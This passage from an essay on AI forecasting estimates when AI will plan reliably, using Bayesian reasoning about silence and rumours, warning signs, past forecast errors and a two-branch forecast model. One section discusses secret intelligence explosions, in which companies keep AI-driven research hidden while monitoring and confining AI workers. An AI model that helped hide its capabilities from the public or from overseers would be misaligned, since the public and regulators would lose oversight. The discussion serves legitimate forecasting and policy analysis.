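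A small community can therefore make a breakthrough easier or harder to detect. News travels fast, as in 1939, and silence can be conspicuous, as in 1942, but it may also be that only a handful of people have to keep quiet. Suppose each person who understands a breakthrough independently has a 1% chance per year of revealing it. The secret then has a 90% chance of surviving the year if 10 people understand it, a 37% chance if 100 do, and almost none if 1,000 do. The risk depends on how many people understand the whole project, which is why the Manhattan Project could employ more than 100,000 workers, most of whom had no idea what they were making.

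An idea that makes AI plan reliably would probably fall between these cases. Someone might first write it down as privately as Cocks did, but turning it into a working system would take computing power, engineers and months of testing, and each of these would involve more people who could disclose it.

### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a forecaster should conclude from hearing nothing. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that somebody has already made the breakthrough. Let d be the probability that news of it would have reached the forecaster by now if it had happened. Silence then has two possible explanations. Either the breakthrough has happened and the news has not arrived, which has probability p(1 − d), or it has not happened, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that it has happened despite the silence is therefore

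p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p = 10% and d = 0.8, this is 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. With d = 0.3, it is 0.07/0.97, or 7.2%. The next table adds a forecaster who starts at 30%. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance that news would have arrived | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 23.1% |

People who are reassured by the absence of news usually assume a high d without saying so, and d is easy to overestimate because several things must all happen before a forecaster learns of a breakthrough. If there is an 80% chance that the breakthrough would happen in a group the forecaster follows, a 75% chance that a report would then get out, and a 50% chance that the forecaster would recognise its importance, d is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.3. None of these assumptions is especially pessimistic. For someone who read about Q* in 2023,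 50% would have been a fair estimate of the chance of recognising its importance.

Forecasters can apply the same arithmetic to rumours. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a breakthrough has happened, then hears a rumour of one. If there would be an 80% chance of such a rumour after a real breakthrough and a 20% chance without one, the probability that the breakthrough is real rises to 31%. If the chance of a false rumour is 50% instead, it rises only to 15%.

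The probability d also depends on how long ago the breakthrough happened, because news needs time to spread. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, and that a hidden one becomes public at a constant rate μ, which is higher. Compare the chance that the breakthrough occurred s years ago and is still hidden with the chance that it has not occurred at all. The ratio is λe^(−(μ−λ)s) for each moment s. Adding these up over a long silence gives odds of λ/(μ − λ), which is a probability of

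λ / μ.

When no breakthrough has been announced, the chance that one already exists in secret equals the median time such a secret lasts divided by the median wait for the breakthrough. If the median wait is ten years and secrets last ten months, as o1's did, the chance is 8%. If secrets last four months, it is 3%. If they last four years, about as long as Cocks's method preceded its public discovery, it is 40%.

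A lack of news today is weak evidence about the future. If the breakthrough has not happened, a ten-year median wait gives it a 29% chance of happening in the next five years, and hearing nothing today does not change that figure. A forecaster who also thought there was a 10% chance that it had already happened would start with a 36% chance of a breakthrough by the end of the five years. Silence would lower that to 31% if d = 0.8, or to 34% if d = 0.3. Even a forecaster certain to have heard any news could not go below 29%.

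A forecaster can infer more about the next few years from a lack of published results if the breakthrough has visible prerequisites. LeCun said in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated hierarchical planning in which the system had learned the levels of detail. People had always designed them by hand, for example by giving a robot dog one program to choose a route to the kitchen and another to move its legs. If chores in an unfamiliar house require learned levels, and if researchers would publish early demonstrations, the absence of any would be a reason to expect several more years of work. But the forecaster has to be sure that the step is necessary. GPT-5 would have surprised researchers who had waited for language models to acquire a separate search program before taking their planning seriously.

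### Would anyone agree that it was coming?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that early signs may exist without persuading people. He cited a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat with the student and ignored it, only 10% did. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is more useful as a shared signal than as evidence of fire. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no event of this kind before AGI, and he thought respectable people would go on saying that AGI was decades away despite the early signs.

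He added that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%, and three years later he built the first reactor. These examples don't show how often insiders are wrong, because people remember the failed forecasts and don't collect the cases in which an inventor said 50 years and was right.

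Yudkowsky also described asking a conference panel for the least impressive thing that AI would definitely not do within two years. After a long pause, one panellist named a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The forecast held for the two years, but language models passed 80% within months after that.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubted that fear of looking foolish explains as much as Yudkowsky thought, and pointed out that people often respond to dangers that have no alarm, arguing about ambiguous evidence while some act before others. She thought it was a mistake to see public discussion of AI as waiting for a single event that settles the matter, since smaller signals can partly serve the same purpose. Later events gave her some support. In March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4,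 thousands of people, including Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, even though there was no general agreement that AGI was near.

Yudkowsky predicted that signs of a breakthrough would not produce general agreement, and they have not. In the surveys of 2026, some researchers thought AGI already existed, while others expected it only decades later. His claim still allows that careful observers could see a breakthrough coming.

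Forecasters can do without a consensus if they choose a warning sign in advance. Suppose AI counts as planning reliably once it completes 80% of eight-hour software projects, and the warning sign is the first published result above 20%. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent needs a half-life of 3.4 hours to reach 20% and 24.9 hours to reach 80%. That increase takes 2.85 doublings, so if the half-life doubles every four months, the warning sign would appear about 11 months before AI reaches 80%.

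Secrecy shortens this warning time. If companies publish results months after a model exists, the warning comes that many months late, while the capability still arrives inside the company on schedule. The table shows the remaining warning time for delays like those of Mythos, GPT-4 and o1.

| Doubling time | Results published after 1 month | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 19 months' warning | 13 months' warning | 10 months' warning |
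| 4 months | 10 months' warning | 4 months' warning | 1 month's warning |
| 2 months | 5 months' warning | 1 month too late | 4 months too late |

An alarm like this gives advance warning only if the capability improves gradually. If a missing idea took agents from below 20% to above 80% in one step, the alarm would go off only when the capability arrived.

### When AI agents do much of the research

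The last row of the table is the most worrying if AI speeds up its own development, because a delay that is harmless at today's pace could then cover the whole period in which a warning would have been useful. If the length of feasible tasks doubles every four months, ten months of secrecy hides two and a half doublings, or about a sixfold increase. If it doubles every two months, the same delay hides five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. The jumps between public releases would also be larger. With a new model every six months, each would handle tasks about three times as long as the last at the slower pace, and eight times as long at the faster one.

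Companies might also have more reason to keep quiet in future. At present they release models because they need customers, investors and recruits. Buck and Anders expect competition to keep shortening release delays in the near term, but they think this could reverse if one company pulls ahead because AI is accelerating its research. A company with a secure lead could keep its best model for internal use. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of such a project would also fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention.

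AI agents would also make secrets easier to keep. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company can monitor everything an AI worker does, erase its memory and stop it from leaving the building, none of which it could do to human staff. A small group of researchers might direct thousands of agents. If the number of people who understood a breakthrough fell from 300 to 30, each with the same 1% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that it stayed secret for a year would rise from 5% to 74%.

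The post considers a secret intelligence explosion plausible but somewhat unlikely, partly because training may require contact with millions of customers and because investors want to see products. Data centres are visible from space, but they look the same whether they are serving the public or running experiments, and companies would have built most of them before any acceleration began. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out, but that would not help the public much. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from most of Congress while Soviet spies reported on it to Moscow.

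An employee who raised the alarm might not be believed. The post points out that a message announcing astonishing progress inside an AI company would look like the hype people already ignore. One commenter added that a company could make this worse by spreading false leaks. A whistleblower would need documents, such as records of the system doing research by itself. Reuters never saw the letter about Q*, and later reporting did not connect it with Altman's dismissal, as Understanding AI noted.

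Disclosure rules could raise d again. Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish the best scores achieved by any of their internal models and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. A California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office regular reports on risks from models they use internally, but the public does not automatically see them. If companies had to publish their internal scores every month, a planning breakthrough large enough to affect those scores would become visible within weeks. A missed deadline would also attract attention, as the physicists' missing papers did in 1942.

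## Correcting for past errors and combining the estimates

Outsiders can compare earlier forecasts with what happened, even though they can't know what a company is keeping secret. Since the 1950s, people have predicted when AI would gain various abilities, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to show which events forecasters tend to expect too late and which too early.

### A limit that lasted six months

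In March 2024, Newport wrote on his blog that no matter how big developers made LLMs or how intensely they trained them, "they can't perform true planning". Researchers at Microsoft had given GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The total has to rise by 14, so the 4 must become a 6. GPT-4 got it wrong. Others had found that it struggled with stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi and scheduling shipments. Newport argued that all these tasks require simulating the future, and that an LLM can't do this because its network has no way to go back or explore alternatives.

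Six months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, which solved nearly all of PlanBench's ordinary block-stacking tasks. By 2026 the best LLM matched specialised planners. Newport had offered the block-stacking failures as evidence, and more training largely removed them. He could still answer that this isn't true planning, since he never said what would count as true planning.

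His mistake was to treat a limit of the network as a limit of the whole system. A reader pointed out under the post that a model can build on the text it has already written. Anyone who says today that current methods lack some necessary part could be making the same mistake. Even if the network lacks that part, developers may be able to supply it through training, written intermediate steps or the software around the model.

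He was also unlucky with his timing. Reuters had reported on Q* four months before he wrote, so OpenAI probably already had an early form of o1. His advice to watch for combinations of language models and planning programs has held up better.

### Scores that rose faster than expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports on a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and the experts had given 8.6%.

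A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On this question the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both very poor.

One such miss proves little, because somebody who makes 40 forecasts of 2.3% should expect about one of the events to happen. But the superforecasters also gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results AI achieved on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. All four results came from faster progress in language models than people had expected, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake than as four. Had the four questions been independent, the chance of all four outcomes would have been about 1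 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel was also too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, had reported 0% for the best model working without tools.

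This may not be several years of progress at once, because the set had only 15 problems, as a commenter under the institute's post points out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the forecast of 14% implied about two. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 58%. The problems also change over time, so scores on later sets may be lower. The 2026 forecast was still too low, because the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more regardless of later scores.

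People who follow AI closely have made more accurate forecasts over short periods. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 survey respondents made about the end of 2025. Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| What they forecast | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
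| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of the forecasts' accuracy is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% early on, and the organisers updated the figures they showed respondents several weeks after the survey opened. The revenue figure respondents saw was already out of date, which explains only part of the error in their revenue forecasts.

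### Forecasts that came too early

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. It was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to Conversable Economist (2020), Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He and Newell also made four predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would be the world chess champion unless the rules barred it.

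Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the wait was 40 years. *ComputerChess History* attributes the failed forecast to a gross underestimate of how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model. Deep Blue won mainly by fast search, so it did not have to overcome the difficulty of modeling human thought, which had held up another approach.

Self-driving cars are a closer parallel to reliable planning. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla gave its first paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat.

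Cars could drive themselves impressively long before they could do it unsupervised. Suppose a car handles 99.9% of junctions correctly and a commuter crosses 30 a day. A journalist on a half-hour test ride would probably see no mistakes, but the commuter would see about one a month. Much of the delay came from rare situations, which an agent must also handle if it has to succeed 99 times in 100.

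Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The tournament's participants were too cautious about AI test scores, which suggests that the direction of the error depends on the kind of event as well as on the forecaster's temperament.

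Some well-known forecasts can't be scored. A December 2025 article in *Cal Newport*, RealClearBooks' archive of his articles, opens with Sam Altman's prediction that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'". No outcome could have proved him wrong, because the prediction contains the word "may" and no test of what joining the workforce means.

### Ninety-five dates and a spreadsheet

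The best-known study of past AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI with human-like abilities, and reduced each of those 95 to a single median year. Experts' predictions varied widely. The most common prediction, regardless of who made it, was that such AI was 15 to 25 years away. They found no support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

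The most quoted conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this rested on a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The column they used seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and four others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

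Armstrong then sorted the predictions by group. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of the predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years. The shares were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and we can't tell from them which group is right, because most of the predicted dates had not arrived.

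The differences may also come from who joins each group. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It considers AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds, but still fairly informative.

### What the record can correct

Until an event happens, the only forecasts of it that can be proved wrong are those that gave too early a date. Simon and Newell had clearly missed by 1968, but someone who said in 1957 that a computer chess champion was 200 years away would have looked sensible until 1997. The record of AGI forecasts therefore contains many that are known to have been too optimistic and almost none known to have been too pessimistic, and it would look much the same even if most forecasters had been too pessimistic. Lists of benchmarks that AI has beaten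 are biased the other way, because they omit the benchmarks it hasn't beaten.

A forecaster can still adjust a date for the type of event. Past predictions have tended to be too late for high scores on tests with clear answers, and too early for machines that must work dependably in the physical world. This is a reason to move the date somewhat earlier for METR-style software tasks and somewhat later for chores in an unfamiliar house. The correction should be modest because the evidence consists of only a few independent cases.

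Simple methods also have a good record. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical member's, but it still did not beat the formula. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit such a formula. Where a trend exists, though, a forecaster should start with it and depart from it only for good reasons.

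Correcting for a pattern in other people's revisions is riskier. Metaculus users predicted in 2021 that the first general AI would arrive in 2049, then revised the date to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Yudkowsky. Someone who noticed this trend in 2023 might have expected it to continue and chosen a date several years earlier than 2033. By July 2026, the Metaculus forecast had moved only to October 2032.

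We can't tell from forecasters' past scores whether AI still lacks an idea it needs to plan reliably, because a forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about how much they matter. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

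### A forecast with two branches

The extrapolation of time horizons assumes that current methods are enough, and the models with an arrival rate assume that they aren't. A forecaster who is unsure can use both. Let w be the probability that current methods suffice. The probability of arrival by a date t is then

P(t) = w × S(t) + (1 − w) × M(t),

where S(t) is the probability of arrival by t if current methods suffice, and M(t) is the probability if an idea is missing.

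Suppose, for illustration, that the event is an AI completing month-long METR-style tasks 80% of the time. Doubling times of four and seven months put this in April 2028 and September 2029. A forecaster might therefore say that if current methods suffice, the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is 75%, which leaves a quarter for a slowdown. If an idea is missing, suppose the median wait is ten years. At a constant rate, that gives about 19% in the three years to the end of 2029. (Allowing time to develop the idea would lower this figure.)

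With w = 0.7, the combined probability is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 19%, or about 58%. With w = 0.2, it is about 30%. Two people who disagree only about w can therefore differ by 28 percentage points. The table extends the example to later dates, assuming probabilities of 95% and 99% if current methods suffice.

| Arrival by the end of | 2029 | 2032 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If current methods suffice | 75% | 95% | 99% |
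| If an idea is missing | 19% | 34% | 50% |
| Combined, w = 0.7 | 58% | 77% | 84% |
| Combined, w = 0.2 | 30% | 46% | 60% |

The combined median falls before the end of 2029 for w = 0.7 and around the end of 2033 for w = 0.2. Averaging the medians of the two branches instead of their probabilities is a mistake. If one branch has its median in 2028 and the other in 2036, the equally weighted average of the medians is 2032, but the formula already gives a 47% probability by the end of 2029.

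The formula also shows which assumption each person should check most carefully. An optimist with w = 0.7 should check the trend, because lowering the trend-based estimate from 75% to 60% reduces their forecast for 2029 by about ten points, but a sceptic's (w = 0.2) by only three. The sceptic should check the arrival rate of the missing idea, because raising the median wait from 10 years to 20 reduces their forecast from 30% to 23%, but the optimist's only from 58% to 55%.

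Real forecasters hold views close to w = 0.2. *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, expected that no known method would lead to AGI and that the missing insights were roughly 5 to 15 years away. A reply gave a route to AGI through LLMs about a 20% chance. The post has a mixed record so far. It predicted that GPT-5 would be a disappointing upgrade, but GPT-5 solved ten times as many planning tasks as GPT-4.1. It also expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which was too early. Its claim that reinforcement learning would work poorly where answers are hard to check has held up better, since in late 2026 METR still found models weaker at tasks that require judgment.

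### Observations that should change the weight

Forecasters can more easily be honest about new evidence if they decide beforehand what would count. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) describes a slow scenario and a fast one and lists observations that would distinguish them. In the fast scenario, agents maintain and adapt coherent plans over several hours, customers use them for longer and longer jobs, and at least one breakthrough as large as reasoning models arrives every year. In the slow scenario, agents remain poor at moving between subtasks and at deciding when to revise the overall plan.

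Researchers have also asked forecasters in advance how they would react to new results. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute gave eight experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical results and asked what each would imply for the pace of AI progress. In an earlier project by the institute, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI looked for questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

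Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds that current methods suffice are w / (1 − w). After an observation, the forecaster multiplies these odds by the probability of the observation if current methods suffice, divided by its probability if an idea is missing. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and forecasters should replace them with their own.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance if methods suffice | Chance if an idea is missing | 0.7 becomes | 0.2 becomes |
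|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% horizon passes 24 hours | 80% | 40% | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| A system built with current methods does set chores in 20 unfamiliar houses | 40% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The 80% horizon stops rising for a year while spending grows | 15% | 60% | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Customers pay for week-long projects that nobody supervises | 60% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| A company shows one striking success | 100% | 88% | 0.73 | 0.22 |

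Each change of 0.1 in w moves the forecast for the end of 2029 by nearly six points.

A longer horizon should raise w only moderately. Mythos Preview's horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so the horizon would have to double every six or seven months to reach 24 hours by the end of 2027. The trend could easily continue that far and then reach a limit. A longer horizon should also change the dates within the first branch, because it is evidence about the doubling time.

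Success in unfamiliar surroundings would be stronger evidence, because people who think an idea is missing expect current methods to fail there. But if the machine relied on a new way of learning a world model, w should not rise, because the missing idea has been found. The forecaster should then replace the estimated wait for the idea with an estimate of the time needed to develop it.

A stalled trend should lower w if developers are still increasing their spending. If they have cut their budgets, the stall may show only that progress depends on spending. A forecaster should check a second measure before concluding that progress has stopped, because METR might have run out of hard enough tasks. One option is Epoch AI's capability index, whose highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

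A product that works unsupervised is good evidence because its buyers lose money when it fails. A launch or press release is not enough, so the forecaster should look for customers who have renewed their contracts and no longer employ anyone to check the results.

If a stall would lower w, a year without one has to raise it. With the figures in the table, a forecaster who starts at 0.7 should go down to 0.37 after a stalled year and up to 0.83 otherwise. A stall has a probability of 28.5% and no stall 71.5%, so the average weighted by these probabilities is still 0.7. Forecasters who lower w after every stall but don't raise it after steady progress will drift towards pessimism whatever happens, and those who do the reverse will drift towards optimism.

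The passage of time without success is also evidence. If AI still can't complete the month-long tasks at the end of 2029, a forecaster who began at 0.7 should be down to about 0.42, even without any other news.

### Why one demonstration should move the weight little

A demonstration shows that a system can succeed, which is often already known, but gives little evidence of how often it does. Suppose the best agent completes a certain kind of project 90% of the time if current methods suffice, but only 10% of the time if an idea is missing. A company tries 20 projects and publishes a video of the best result. The better agent is practically certain to succeed at least once, and the worse agent has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of doing so. The video is almost equally likely in both cases, so w, the probability that current methods suffice, should rise only from 0.7 to 0.73.

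If an independent laboratory chose the 20 projects and reported all the results, the good agent would have a 96% chance of completing at least 16, and the poor one would have almost no chance. The same number of attempts would then leave little doubt about which agent was being tested. A forecaster who sees an impressive demonstration should therefore ask how many attempts there were and who chose the task.

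A record score, a demonstration and an enthusiastic review for the same model may all reflect a single improvement, so multiplying the odds once for each would count that improvement three times.

Experienced people can change their minds quickly. Wiblin, a podcast host, recalls that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Karpathy may have been revising his view of how useful agents already were rather than his ten-year estimate. But to go from w = 0.2 to w = 0.7, a forecaster needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely if current methods suffice as if an idea is missing. No single observation in the table is that strong. If AI could do chores in unfamiliar houses and complete week-long projects unsupervised, the two together would be enough, provided they were separate achievements.
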